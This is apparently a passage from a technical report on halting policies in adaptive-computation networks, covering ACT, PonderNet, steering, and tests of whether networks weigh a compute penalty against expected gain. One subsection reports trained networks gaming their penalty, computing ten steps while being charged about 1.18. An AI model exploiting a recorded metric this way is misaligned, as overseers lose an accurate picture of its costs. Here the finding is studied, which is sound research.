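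If the compute penalty varies and appears in the input, a probe will probably find it in the early layers whether or not it affects stopping. Finding the penalty represented where the network decides whether to halt, on the same scale as the expected gain, would be more useful evidence. Researchers would also need to vary a prompt's wording separately from the penalty it states, because the probe might otherwise detect a general tone of urgency.

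If the network represents the compute penalty and subtracts it from a separate gain, that would rule out both the amortized rule and the folded-in values. Finding a representation of the penalty alone would rule out neither, for the same reason that finding a decodable gain does not. A tendency toward less computation or fewer moves also does not show that the network represents a penalty. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) found that a puzzle-playing network trained with a penalty for every move favors short paths because its planning process completes them first, although the activations that encode the paths do not reflect their length.

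### Test 3: editing the gain or the price shifts stopping by the right amount

Researchers can test whether the network uses a quantity by changing that quantity and observing when the network stops. Truong credits Ravfogel and colleagues with the standard that such experiments should change one factor, leave the rest as intact as possible, and test a directional prediction from theory.

For halting, the theory predicts the size of the effect as well as its direction. In the original example, a network that weighs computation against loss should stop at step 1 if its internal price is above 0.20, at step 2 if the price is between 0.10 and 0.20, at step 3 between 0.04 and 0.10, at step 4 between 0.01 and 0.04, and at step 5 below 0.01. Raising the price from 0.05 to 0.09 should change nothing, but raising it to 0.11 should remove a step. With the price at 0.05, raising the estimated gain of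 the fourth step from 0.04 to 0.06 should add a step. On the unsolvable input, cutting the price should have no effect unless the price reaches zero.

Networks that forecast further ahead allow another check. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke et al., 2024) defines search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the best. A halting policy that searched in this sense would forecast the loss at several stopping points, and editing the forecast for a distant one should change whether it halts now. On the plateau, for instance, raising the forecast loss at step 4 from 0.00 to 0.40 should make the network stop at step 1, because three more steps would then reduce the loss by only 0.10 while adding a compute penalty of 0.15.

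If editing a network's estimate of how much another step would reduce the loss changes when it stops, the network may still be comparing values for continuing and stopping that already include the compute penalty. Raising the value of continuing would have the same effect. Editing the network's representation of the penalty is more informative. If researchers can change it separately and the stopping points move as predicted on several kinds of input, neither a comparison of such values nor a learned rule that maps inputs directly to halting decisions explains the result well.

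### Why a direction that shortens output may be only a stop switch

In *The Halt Vector*, Jayabahu and Adeleke (2026) steered a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model by adding a chosen direction to its activations. To get this direction, they took the model's average activations after its probability for the start of the correct answer had become high and stayed there, and subtracted the average from before that point. The more of this direction they added, the shorter the reasoning became, with a correlation of −0.82 between steering strength and reasoning length.

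Jayabahu and Adeleke give a simpler explanation for this effect than an increase in the network's internal compute penalty. The direction separates late positions in the reasoning from early ones, so adding it pushes the model toward committing to an answer and stopping, as it does at the end. This would shorten the reasoning under any of the three accounts, because every halting policy has some final quantity that makes stopping more likely. In a network with the threshold rule, the push acts like a higher threshold on the loss. In a network that weighs computation against loss only one step ahead, it acts exactly like a higher penalty, so even precise measurements of stopping points could not show whether the direction represents the penalty or only makes stopping more likely.

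With a longer forecast, the two edits have different effects, because the network multiplies the per-step penalty by the number of steps. After step 1 on the plateau, continuing for three more steps reduces the loss by 0.50 and adds a penalty of 0.15, for a net advantage of 0.35. A constant push toward stopping must exceed 0.35 to end the computation there. Raising the per-step penalty by 0.12 is enough, because it adds 0.36 over three steps.

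How the network uses extra steps also matters. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) steered models toward and away from a region of activations associated with ending. Weak steering adjusted the output length smoothly and barely affected accuracy, but under strong steering the added length no longer reflected meaningful computation. If a network weighs computation against loss, lowering its internal compute penalty should make it take extra steps that it predicts will reduce the loss. Longer output full of repetition is therefore poor evidence that an edit changed that penalty.

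Some steering directions seem to affect more than the final decision to stop. In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), steering toward longer reasoning made the end marker less likely and words that introduce reflection more likely. Changing the end marker's score directly gave unstable results, so the paper interprets the changed score as a result of planning and not its cause. Even if the model plans a length, it could do so by associating lengths with types of question, without weighing the benefit of more computation against the penalty.

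### How an edit can create the mechanism it seems to find

Editing a network's activations sometimes changes its behavior as predicted, but by activating a pathway that the network does not normally use. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show how. Suppose one direction in the activations varies with the compute penalty but has no effect on later layers, while a perpendicular direction could change the stopping point but never varies with the penalty. A researcher looking for a single "penalty direction" may find one halfway between them. If a low-penalty run and a high-penalty run differ by 2 units along the first direction, copying the high-penalty run's value along the halfway direction into the low-penalty run adds 1 unit along each of the two original directions. The network then stops earlier, as it would under a higher penalty, although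 the direction that made it stop carries no information about the penalty in normal use.

Researchers can check whether a learned direction exaggerates an effect by also copying the network's whole state at the same place. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of copying perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of copying all of it, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only when the rest pushes the other way. In one of their examples, a learned direction moved a model's answer three times as far as copying the whole state did. Most of this kind of excess disappeared when they trained the direction with an objective that didn't reward ever larger effects. For example, if copying the whole state from a run with a compute penalty of 0.15 moved the stop from step 3 to step 2, a learned penalty direction that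 moved it to step 1 would overstate the network's own response.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han et al., 2025) shows that common interventions often produce activations unlike natural ones. Some of these differences are harmless, but in the paper's constructed examples others activate hidden pathways that lead to the expected behavior. Small edits that stay within the range of natural activations are therefore more convincing evidence than large ones.

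A test could also find the weighing algorithm in any network. To test whether a network implements an algorithm, researchers need a map between its activations and the algorithm's variables, such as the reduction in loss from further computation and the compute penalty. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if this map can be arbitrarily complex, any network can match any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. In their experiments, such maps scored perfectly on a language task even with randomly initialized models. A simple map, such as a linear one, avoids this result but may miss variables that the network encodes in a more complicated way.

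### Test 4: stopping stays sensible on new gain profiles

Stopping well on many unfamiliar gain profiles, such as the unsolvable input and the plateau, would exclude narrow amortized rules, including the threshold rule and fixed step counts. It would not exclude a network whose accurate value estimates already include the compute penalty, since the penalty has not changed.

Broader rules can also behave much like a weigher. For example, the rule "stop when the last step lowered the loss by 0.10 or less" stops at step 3 in the original example and at step 2 on the unsolvable input, only one step later than the weigher. On the plateau it stops too early, at step 2, but the one-step weigher also stops too early, at step 1. Distinguishing such rules from weighing requires profiles on which past progress poorly predicts future gains, and the network must have some way to recognize those profiles.

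A network that fails on a new profile may still be weighing computation against loss. For example, it may run for a long time on an unsolvable problem because it overestimates the gain from continuing, even though it weighs that estimate correctly against the compute penalty. Researchers can check this by comparing the stopping point with both the true gain and the network's own estimate of the gain, if they have found one.

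When researchers cannot measure the whole gain profile, they can use a rougher check from Hay and colleagues, which applies to decisions based on simulations. The optimal policy's expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the penalty per computation. If perfect information could improve the choice by 0.50 and the penalty is 0.05 per computation, the optimal policy averages no more than ten computations. A policy that averages more is not optimal at that penalty, although it may still be weighing computation against loss with inaccurate estimates.

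### Test 5: stopping follows a changed price without retraining

Retraining a network under a new compute penalty would not show how it decides when to stop. Retraining the threshold network with a penalty of 0.15 could raise its threshold from 0.25 to 0.35. It would then stop at step 2 on the original example, as the weigher does. Retraining would also update the values in a network that had the old penalty built into them. In both cases the training process adapts to the new penalty, so the change is not evidence of what the trained network does at run time.

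*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) makes this distinction part of its definition of an agent, which is a system that would adapt its behavior if its actions had different effects. A thermostat alone is not an agent by this definition, because it would keep switching the heater on in the cold even if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with its design process is an agent, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues likewise say that in reinforcement learning the training process generally adapts but the frozen policy generally does not.

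The test therefore has to change the compute penalty while the weights stay fixed, and the network must be able to detect the change, for example from a number in its input. If the stopping point then moves from step 3 to step 2, the network is not following a rule that ignores the penalty or using values that include only the old one. It might still have learned to associate penalties with step counts. A network trained at penalties of 0.05 and 0.15 might simply take three steps at the lower penalty and two at the higher one. It might also have learned a separate set of values for each penalty, with that penalty already included.

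New combinations of penalty and loss reduction help distinguish these possibilities. Suppose the loss on a new input is 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.08 after steps 1 to 4, and the penalty is 0.15 per step. The second and third steps reduce the loss by 0.30 and 0.20, but the fourth reduces it by only 0.02. A network that weighs computation against loss therefore stops at step 3, while one that uses the memorized association stops at step 2. Penalties that never appeared in training are a harder test, particularly for a network that learned separate values for each penalty.

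A network may also fail this test even though it weighs computation against loss. It may compare gains with a fixed compute penalty stored in its weights, and never have learned to use a penalty given in its input. Changing the input penalty would then have no effect, and the network would still stop at step 3. The informative experiment for such a network is to edit the internal penalty directly.

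## The halting unit of Adaptive Computation Time

The halting unit in Graves's Adaptive Computation Time (ACT) is simple enough that we can write out everything that determines when the network stops and check whether the compute penalty is part of it.

### From halting activations to a stopping point

A flag in the input marks the first update for each item, so the network can distinguish a new item from a repeated one. After the nth update, the halting unit computes

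h(n) = σ(W · s(n) + b)

Here s(n) is the state, W is a list of weights, and b is a bias, a constant that training adjusts along with the weights. The sigmoid function σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The network adds up these halting activations and stops at the first step, N, where the total reaches 0.99.

Suppose the activations are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7. The running total is 0.2, then 0.5, then 1.2, so the network stops after three steps. It then averages the three steps' outputs, weighting each by its activation except the last, which is weighted by the remainder R, or 1 minus the sum of the earlier activations. Here R is 0.5, so the weights are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The network averages its states in the same way and carries the result forward to the next item. Graves preferred averaging to picking a stopping point at random, because random choices would make the gradient noisy.

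The ponder cost of an item is N + R, or 3.5 in this example. The training loss is

task loss + tau × (sum of the ponder costs over the sequence)

Graves wants to reduce N, but N has no useful gradient because it changes only in whole steps. Training therefore treats N as a constant, and the penalty acts only through R, as *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) points out. Reducing R shifts weight to earlier steps. Once those steps' weights total 0.99, the network stops a step sooner.

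### What the gradient compares

For any step before the last, the derivative of the training loss with respect to h(n) is

u · (y(n) − y(N)) + v · (s(n) − s(N)) − tau

where y(n) is the output at step n, u is the gradient of the task loss with respect to the averaged output, and v is its gradient with respect to the averaged state. Each term follows from the way the weights add up to 1. Raising h(n) by a small amount d gives step n that much more weight and the last step that much less. The averaged output therefore moves by d × (y(n) − y(N)), which changes the task loss by u times as much. The averaged state moves in the same way, and v captures the effect on later items in the sequence. R falls by d, which lowers the penalty by tau × d. The derivative for the last step is zero, because its weight is R whatever its own activation.

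Suppose tau is 0.01. Moving weight from the last step to step 1 would raise the task loss at a rate of 0.04, and moving it to step 2 would raise it at a rate of 0.005. Subtracting tau from each rate gives the derivatives of the total loss, which are 0.03 for h(1) and −0.005 for h(2), so training lowers h(1) and raises h(2). In effect, the training algorithm compares how much the later steps reduced the task loss with the compute penalty for using them.

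That is close to the ideal stopping rule, but training applies it in hindsight, calculating the derivative after the last step's output and the correct answer are known. The halting unit receives only the current state as input, so it can at most learn to predict the result of the comparison from that state.

Tau appears only in the loss and its gradients, not in any calculation the network performs at run time. The run-time calculations use the input, the state, the trained weights and biases, the threshold of 0.99 and a cap on the number of steps, which Graves usually set to 100. Tau's influence could reach beyond the halting unit's weights and bias, because the gradient passes back through the unit into the weights that produce the state.

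### How one bias could hold the price

The absence of tau from the run-time equations does not rule out run-time weighing. Suppose one component of the state, g, is an accurate estimate of how much the next step will reduce the loss. Training could give the halting unit a weight of −k on g, no weight on anything else, and a bias of k × tau. The unit would then compute

h(n) = σ(k × (tau − g(n)))

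If k is large, h(n) is almost 0 while the expected gain exceeds tau, and almost 1 once it falls below. In the previous section's main example, the steps after the first reduce the loss by 0.20, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01, and the penalty per step is 0.05. With k at 500, the bias is 25, and the halting activation is almost 0 after steps 1 and 2 and 0.993 after step 3, so the network correctly stops at step 3. Raising the bias to 55 would have the same effect as a penalty of 0.11 and make the network stop at step 2, so the bias would be an internal penalty in this network.

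The same design can accommodate longer forecasts. Continuing is worthwhile if some number of further steps would reduce the loss by more than tau per step on average, so g would need to estimate the highest average reduction per step that any continuation would give. On the previous section's plateau, where the loss falls only at step 4, that value is about 0.17 after step 1, so the network should stop there if tau is higher.

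However, the same unit can implement rules that don't weigh the gain from more computation against the compute penalty, and in these rules the bias doesn't represent the penalty. If the state contains an estimate of the current loss instead of the gain, a weight of −500 and a bias of 125 make the network stop once the loss is below 0.25. If the state contains a signal that the calculation has finished, a positive weight on that signal is enough.

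The value of the bias would not tell us which kind of network we have. Graves initialized it to 1 in every network to prevent very long computations early in training, and a constant component in the state could add to it or cancel it. The original experiments did not examine which features of the state the weights W detect, so they provide only behavioral evidence on the question.

### Parity, where partial progress earns nothing

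In the parity task, the network receives a vector of 64 numbers. A random number of them, from 1 to 64, are set to 1 or −1 at random, and the rest are 0. The network must determine whether the number of ones is odd. Graves trained 20 copies of a small recurrent network with 128 units at each of many values of the compute penalty between 0.0001 and 1. Without ACT, the network could take only one step, and its average error was almost 40%, compared with 50% for guessing. With ACT, the average error was below 5% when the penalty was 0.03 or less.

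In the more successful networks, the number of steps grew roughly in proportion to the number of bits. Partial progress on parity does not improve the prediction. As long as a single nonzero entry remains unprocessed, odd and even are equally likely, so the best achievable loss stays at 0.69, the loss from guessing. A network that needs several steps to process the vector would therefore stop after the first if it accurately compared only the next step's reduction in loss with the added compute penalty. The results are evidence against this one-step comparison in the networks that took many steps.

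These results are not evidence against a network that weighs the compute penalty against the loss it forecasts many steps ahead. At a penalty of 0.01 per step, a fall in loss of 0.69 offsets up to 69 further steps, so a network that looked far enough ahead would finish the calculation. A network that stopped whenever it had finished, without weighing the penalty, would do the same.

The variation between networks fits the simpler rule slightly better. When the per-step penalty was low, networks trained with the same penalty solved the task in very different numbers of steps, and in some of those with the lowest penalties the number rose sharply beyond about 32 bits. Graves thought this showed that training can find many correct algorithms, some of them inefficient, and suggested that a higher penalty leads the network to process larger chunks of the vector in each step. On that view, the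 penalty influenced which algorithm the network learned, and the network then ran that algorithm to the end. A network that weighed the penalty against its expected error would usually do the same, even with an inefficient algorithm, because the total penalty at these settings is small compared with the loss of 0.69 from guessing.

Fojo, Campos and Giró-i-Nieto (2018), in *Comparing Fixed and Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, repeated the parity experiment with four penalty weights. At a weight of 0.1, the network took one step per input and never solved the task. But the same kind of network solved it when they fixed the number of steps at two. A second step would have added about 0.1 to the training loss, far less than the 0.69 that guessing added, so the network had not found the best policy for its training objective.

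The likely reason is that an extra step is useless until the network has learned to use it. Early in training the penalty exceeds the benefit, so training removes the step before the benefit can develop. Stopping after one step might then be the right policy for the resulting network, since it has never learned to use another. If so, its stopping point would reflect a comparison made during training that underestimated how useful a second step could become.

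### Logic, addition and sorting

In the logic task, each input contains two bits and a list of one to ten logic gates to apply in sequence. Without ACT, about 20% of the network's answer sequences contained a mistake. With ACT and a compute penalty of 0.01 or less, almost none did. Many of the networks trained with the lowest penalties averaged five or six steps, about the average number of gates.

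Some networks, however, took more than 10 steps to evaluate a single gate. A network that accurately weighed the benefit of more computation against the penalty would have stopped much sooner, because further steps gain nothing once the gate has been evaluated. The networks should have been familiar with these inputs, since lists with one gate were as common in training as lists of any other length. The result favors an imperfect learned rule, although a network that weighed computation using a poor estimate of the gain would make the same mistake. Training with a small penalty would have done little to correct it, because at 0.0001 per step, nine wasted steps add only 0.0009 to the loss.

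Graves suggested that the networks use different methods for short and long lists. Without ACT, error rates rise abruptly above five gates, which may be the longest list the network can learn as one combined operation. If so, the stopping point again depends on which method the network uses.

In the addition task, the network receives up to five numbers of up to five digits each and must output the running total. ACT solved the task at every compute penalty Graves tried. The number of steps rose almost in proportion to the number of digits, and at the highest penalties the network took about one extra step per extra digit. A network that ideally weighed accuracy against the penalty would do this if each step handled one digit, but so would a network that followed a rule matching steps to digits, since the input shows how many digits each number has. The networks took fewer steps per digit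 at higher penalties, but this doesn't distinguish the two explanations either, because Graves trained a new network for each penalty.

In the sorting task, a step's benefit can come much later. The network reads between 2 and 15 numbers, one at a time, and then outputs their order. ACT reduced the error from around 12% to around 6%, but the best networks used about nine times as much computation. They took most of their extra steps near the end of the input, presumably to make the comparisons needed for the outputs that followed. The gradient can reinforce such steps through the term for the averaged state. At run time, a weigher would need to estimate losses on future outputs, while an amortized rule could simply respond to signs that the list was about to end.

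### Pauses in Wikipedia text

The results most favorable to weighing come from text. Graves trained larger networks to predict Wikipedia articles, including the formatting code, one character at a time. The networks took more computation steps at the spaces between words, and more still at commas and full stops. The character after a full stop is easy to predict because it is usually a space, but the network may use the extra steps to prepare for the next sentence.

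One of these networks, trained with a time penalty of 0.006, also processed a passage containing two ID numbers. Their digits are essentially random, so the network's uncertainty and loss were both high, but it did not take extra steps on them. Graves explains that more computation would not have improved the predictions. A network that computed longer whenever its expected loss was high would have taken extra steps on these digits. The halting unit therefore seems to track something closer to the gain from computation than to difficulty.

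Even so, the unit may not estimate the gain. During training, extra steps on ID numbers would have reduced the loss very little, so the −tau term would have pushed the halting activations up whenever such numbers appeared. The network could therefore have learned to stop quickly on digits inside an ID tag and to continue after punctuation. A stronger test would use random text in a format that never appeared in training, where no such association could help.

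ACT also had little overall benefit. Error rates were similar with and without it, and networks took far fewer extra steps than on the other tasks. The pauses show where the network computed more, but not that the extra computation reduced error enough to justify the compute penalty.

### Paying little while computing long

In a footnote, Graves describes networks trained with a different penalty, based on the expected number of steps. The penalty treats each halting activation as the probability of stopping at that step if the network has not already stopped. The networks still stopped when the running total of their halting activations reached the threshold, and they learned to exploit the difference between this stopping rule and the one used to calculate the penalty.

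For example, suppose the first activation is 0.98, the next eight are almost 0 and the tenth is almost 1. The running total stays just below 0.99 until step 10, so the network computes for ten steps. But the penalty is the expected stopping time. With a 98% chance of stopping at step 1 and a 2% chance of stopping at step 10, that is only 1.18 steps. The usual ponder cost, N + R, would be 10.02 for the same computation. The final output has a weight of only 0.02 in the average, but the networks compensated by making their final outputs and states much larger than the earlier ones. A final output 500 times as large as the first would still contribute about ten times as much to the average. The slides *Learning When to Halt With Adaptive Computation Time*, by Graves, Vinyals and colleagues, add that reducing R puts as much weight as possible on the steps before the last, while reducing the expected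 stopping time does not.

Gradient descent favors any change in the weights that lowers the penalized loss, so it can produce this trick, which Graves calls cheating, without the network aiming to lower its recorded penalty. At run time, the network only has to produce one high activation, several low ones and another high one. The trick is clear evidence that training optimized the recorded penalty. It is also evidence against the idea that these networks learned to avoid computation itself, since they ran for many steps that added little to the penalty.

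### Comparisons with a fixed number of steps

If stopping at different points for different inputs brings little benefit, training does little to favor a halting unit that estimates the value of computation. Fojo and colleagues tested this benefit by comparing ACT with a network that takes a fixed number of steps on every input. They counted a task as solved at 98% accuracy.

| Task and method | Solved | Training steps | Average steps per input |
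|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, ACT at a price of 0.01 | yes | 53,000 | 1.81 |
| Parity, ACT at 0.001 | yes | 55,000 | 2.04 |
| Parity, two fixed steps | yes | 22,000 | 2 |
| Addition, ACT at 0.01 | yes | 899,000 | 5.08 |
| Addition, ACT at 0.001 | no | – | 11.91 |
| Addition, three fixed steps | yes | 997,000 | 3 |
| Addition, five fixed steps | yes | 514,000 | 5 |

Two steps are thus enough for parity on up to 64 bits. Many of Graves's networks took more steps for longer inputs because of the algorithms they had learned, not because the task required it. In Fojo and colleagues' experiments, ACT also failed on addition at two of the four penalty values, though it had succeeded at all four in the original experiments. They used a learning rate ten times as high and a different training procedure, so the discrepancy may come from training rather than the halting unit.

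Later comparisons of ACT with fixed computation are mixed. In the slides, a language model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 44 to 39 both with five fixed steps and with an adaptive number that averaged 4.3. *Universal Transformers* (2018) added ACT to a model that applies one set of layers repeatedly. This reduced the average error on 20 question-answering tasks from 5.31% to 4.55% with 1,000 training examples, but only from 0.23% to 0.21% with 10,000. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) found that ACT did as well as three fixed iterations or somewhat better. *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026) describes a trend toward leaving ACT out and cites the complaint by Banino and colleagues that it is unstable and sensitive to the compute penalty. *LT2* (2026) uses a fixed number of iterations in pretraining.

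### When the price has little effect

Changing the compute penalty sometimes makes no difference even when researchers retrain the network. In *Differentiable Adaptive Computation Time for Visual Reasoning*, Eyzaguirre and Soto added ACT to a network that answers questions about images in up to 12 steps. With no penalty, it averaged only 3.2 steps, contrary to the expectation that an unpenalized network will compute for as long as it can. It reached 95.8% accuracy, while a version that always took 12 steps reached 98.6%. Raising the penalty did not change the number of steps, so we cannot assume that a trained halting unit contains the penalty in any form.

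Eyzaguirre and Soto blame the jumps in N and propose a variant whose penalty has a gradient everywhere. At each step, the network outputs a number that limits how much each later step can change the answer. At run time, a fixed formula uses this limit to check whether the second most likely answer could still overtake the first. If it could not, the network stops. For example, four steps might remain, with the two most likely answers at probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05. If each later step can shift the answer by at most 5%, the first answer cannot fall below 0.73 and the second cannot exceed 0.25, so the network stops. If each can shift it by 20%, the bounds are 0.37 and 0.85, so the network continues.

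This variant took fewer steps when trained under a larger compute penalty, and more steps on harder questions. At run time, it calculates how much later steps could change the answer, and it stops only when they cannot change it at all. The formula does not include the penalty. Instead, training under the penalty leads the network to produce tighter limits on how much the answer could change, which lets it stop sooner. A system can therefore evaluate the possible benefit of further computation at run time while its response to the penalty is entirely amortized.

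In language models, changing the compute penalty can move nearly every token from the maximum number of iterations to the minimum. Wu, Heo and Tan (2026), in *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, trained ACT models at seven penalties from 0.0001 to 1, with up to eight iterations per token. At the two lowest penalties, nearly every token got all eight. At the three highest, every token got one, provided that the running total needed to stop was 0.95 or lower. The number varied appreciably between tokens only at 0.01 and 0.03. This pattern is compatible with a policy that weighs the penalty against the benefit of more computation. An ideal policy of that kind would also use the same depth for every token if the penalty were very high or very low. At most of these penalties, however, a strongly positive or negative bias in the halting unit would have been enough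 to produce the same result.

### Whether halting follows gain or difficulty

Inputs that need more steps than any in training provide a harder test. Chen (2026), in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, trained networks to tell whether one point in a gracan be reached from another. On graphs that required longer paths than those in training, an ACT network hardly increased its number of steps, and its accuracy fell to chance on paths of eight or more hops. Chen's own network, which takes as many steps as the user specifies, became accurate on such graphs once it had enough steps. The two networks differ in other ways, so extra steps might not have helped both equally. Still, the ACT network's halting looks more like a rule fitted to the training graphs than an accurate estimate of the gain from continuing.

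None of these studies examined what information in the state the ACT halting unit uses. The closest measurements come from halting units trained, like PonderNet's, toward a preset distribution over step counts. Wu and colleagues compared the number of iterations each token received with its loss after all eight iterations, and with how much the later iterations had reduced that loss. The rank correlation was 0.48 to 0.56 with the final loss, but only 0.21 to 0.23 with the reduction. In their smallest model, the fifth of tokens with the highest final loss received 3.48 iterations on average, although going from one iteration to eight reduced their loss by only 0.12. The middle fifth received slightly fewer, 3.33, although going from one to eight reduced their loss by 0.34. These units' iteration counts followed a token's difficulty more closely than its benefit from more iterations, unlike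 those of the network that spent few steps on random ID numbers.

Training a halting unit to predict the gain from another step may not help much. Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, froze networks that solve modular arithmetic problems and trained new halting units on their states. Units that learned whether another step would reduce the loss tended to stop later than units trained with PonderNet's objective, and achieved a worse balance of accuracy and computation. Stopping when the network was confident in its answer was competitive with both. On problems the network can solve, high confidence usually means that another step would help little, so a halting unit can stop at sensible points based on confidence alone.

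## PonderNet and stopping trained by a prior

Banino and colleagues designed PonderNet as a successor to ACT. It has a similar halting unit, but the unit outputs actual probabilities of stopping. The training loss compares the resulting distribution of stopping times with a prior distribution that the designer chooses in advance. This comparison includes both a compute penalty and a pressure that can favor longer computation.

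### From halting probabilities to the training loss

After step n, the network produces an answer and a halting probability λ(n), the chance that it stops now if it has not stopped already. The probability that it stops at exactly step n is therefore

p(n) = λ(n) × (1 − λ(1)) × … × (1 − λ(n−1))

If the halting probabilities are 0.2, 0.5 and 1, the network stops after one step with probability 0.2, after two with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and after three with probability 0.4. At run time it makes a random draw after each step to determine whether it stops, and it returns the answer from its last step, whereas ACT averages the answers from several steps.

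During training, the network runs for many steps, and the loss is

sum over n of [ p(n) × task loss at step n ] + β × KL(p, prior)

The KL divergence measures how far p is from the prior. It is the average, under p, of the logarithm of the ratio of p(n) to the prior probability of n. The prior is geometric, with the same halting probability, λp, at every step and an average of 1/λp steps. β is the weight of the divergence in the loss, and Banino and colleagues set it to 0.01.

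### What the prior penalizes

Suppose λp is 0.1, so the prior averages 10 steps, and the network also halts with a constant probability at each step. Its divergence from the prior is zero if it averages 10 steps, 0.33 if it averages 20, 0.22 if it averages 5, and 1.02 if it averages 2. Training therefore penalizes such a network for stopping too early as well as too late. Banino and colleagues argue that "naively minimizing the number of steps" is not necessarily a good objective, and that matching a prior encourages the network to explore different stopping times.

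The divergence does contain a charge for computation. If we ignore the cap on the number of steps, it equals

k × (average number of steps − 1) − entropy of p − log λp, where k = −log(1 − λp)

Entropy measures how unpredictable the stopping time is. The first term adds k to the divergence per step, or 0.105 when λp is 0.1, and the second lowers the divergence as entropy rises. A network that always stops at the same step has zero entropy, so only the first term varies. Its divergence is 2.30 if it stops at step 1, 2.51 at step 3 and 3.25 at step 10. Stopping earlier therefore raises the divergence only when it makes the stopping time more predictable.

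"Minimize computation" is therefore a poor description of this outer objective. A network can lower its loss by computing for longer, if that spreads out its stopping times without harming its answers. If we knew the task loss at every step, the distribution with the lowest total loss would give each step a probability proportional to

prior(n) × exp(−task loss at step n / β)

A network that optimized this objective internally would deliberately randomize when it stopped, which has nothing to do with saving computation.

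### Parity with different priors

Banino and colleagues tested PonderNet on Graves's parity task, with vectors of 64 elements. It solved the task at every prior they tried except λp = 0.9, which averages about one step. With λp = 0.1, the network settled at about 3 steps instead of the prior's mean of 10. PonderNet was also more accurate than ACT and used fewer steps. On a set of 20 question-answering tasks, a PonderNet version of the Universal Transformer used 1,658 steps, while the original, with ACT, used 10,161, even though ACT penalizes steps more directly.

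The training loss does not clearly favor the drop from 10 steps to 3, so the drop alone does not show that the network is economizing. Suppose the network can only guess before step 3, with a loss of 0.69, and answers correctly from then on. The halting distribution that minimizes the training loss would give the first two steps almost no probability and follow the prior's shape afterward. With the cap of 20 steps used in these experiments, it would average about 9 steps.

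The number is probably lower because halting also affects what the network learns to compute. Popescu and colleagues point out that each step's task loss is weighted by the probability of halting there. Once halting concentrates around step 3, later answers receive little training and may get worse. Stopping at step 3 is then best for that network, even if another network could have given equally good answers at step 10.

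The same weighting may explain the failure at λp = 0.9. A network that always stopped at step 3 with the right answer would have a total loss of about 0.05, far below the loss of 0.69 from guessing. But under this prior, the probability of stopping at step 3 is only 0.009. If halting stays close to the prior early in training, the network hardly learns to use a third step. Fojo and colleagues' ACT network, which stayed at one step when two would have solved the task, probably failed for a similar reason.

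In larger models, the same β can let the number of steps drift upward. Wu and colleagues trained language models with PonderNet's loss, allowing up to eight iterations per token and using a prior with a mean of about three. At β = 0.01, the average number of iterations predicted by the halting unit rose well above three during training. Tokens ran for more than six iterations even under a rule that stopped them once their cumulative halting probability reached 5%. At β = 0.1, a model could stop after about three iterations per token and still outperform a model without a halting unit that ran for the same number.

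Wu and colleagues then randomly reassigned the step counts among tokens, which removed about two-fifths of this advantage. The halting unit was therefore giving extra steps to tokens that benefited from them, though most of the advantage came from the model's better answers at shallow depths.

### What extrapolation leaves open

In the extrapolation test from the start of the report, which used vectors of 96 elements, PonderNet took about 5 steps and was almost perfectly accurate. ACT's accuracy stayed at chance.

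The network had therefore learned a computation that worked beyond its training examples, and its halting policy did not cut that computation short. But Banino and colleagues compare its 5 steps with the 3 taken by a separate network trained on 64-element vectors, so the comparison does not show a single network taking more steps as its inputs became harder. A network that always took 5 steps on 96-element vectors would also fit the result.

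When a network takes more steps on longer inputs, a compute penalty need not be the reason. In *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026) trained a halting unit without a compute penalty, so the unit could not have learned one from its training. Its reward was the negative of the task loss at a randomly drawn stopping point, plus a small entropy bonus. On binary addition, the unit tended to stop later as the numbers grew longer, including at lengths beyond those in training.

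The extrapolation is also unreliable. On the same addition task, Kuo and colleagues trained networks on numbers with fewer than 20 digits and tested them on numbers with 20 to 60 digits. A PonderNet-style network averaged 29% accuracy on the longer numbers, with a standard deviation of 15 points between training runs, while their own method averaged 45% with a standard deviation of 3. These figures use the best stopping point for each input, chosen using the correct answer, so the variation comes from what the networks learned to compute, not from poor decisions about when to stop.

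### Stopping time as a hidden variable

*Probabilistic Adaptive Computation Time* (Figurnov, Sobolev and Vetrov, 2017) is a precedent for PonderNet's loss. It treats the right number of steps as a latent variable, a quantity that the data do not show directly. Its prior makes each additional step less likely by a factor of exp(−tau). Apart from the cap on steps, this is PonderNet's geometric prior with λp = 1 − exp(−tau).

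Given an input and its correct answer, Bayes' rule says how probable each number of steps is. The probability is proportional to the prior multiplied by the probability that the network gives the correct answer after that many steps. If the task loss is the negative logarithm of the latter, the most probable number of steps is the one that minimizes

task loss after n steps + tau × n

This is the penalized objective from the start of the report. With the earlier example's losses of 0.50, 0.30, 0.20, 0.16 and 0.15 and a penalty of 0.05 per step, the most probable number of steps is again three.

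Finding that number exactly requires the correct answer, which the network does not have at run time. Figurnov and colleagues therefore train a halting unit that takes as input only the features computed so far. This is amortized inference in the technical sense, because training adjusts one set of weights so that, across all the training images, the unit tends to stop where the total is low.

As in ACT, tau appears only in the training objective. At run time, the simplest version stops when the halting probability exceeds 0.5. Figurnov and colleagues tested this rule on image classifiers that could stop separately at each position in an image. It worked almost as well as drawing each stopping decision at random from the halting probabilities, because those probabilities had moved close to 0 or 1. Networks trained with ACT lost at least 5% accuracy under the same rule. PonderNet's loss adds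 a reward for entropy to this kind of objective, so training searches for a good distribution of stopping times instead of the single best one.

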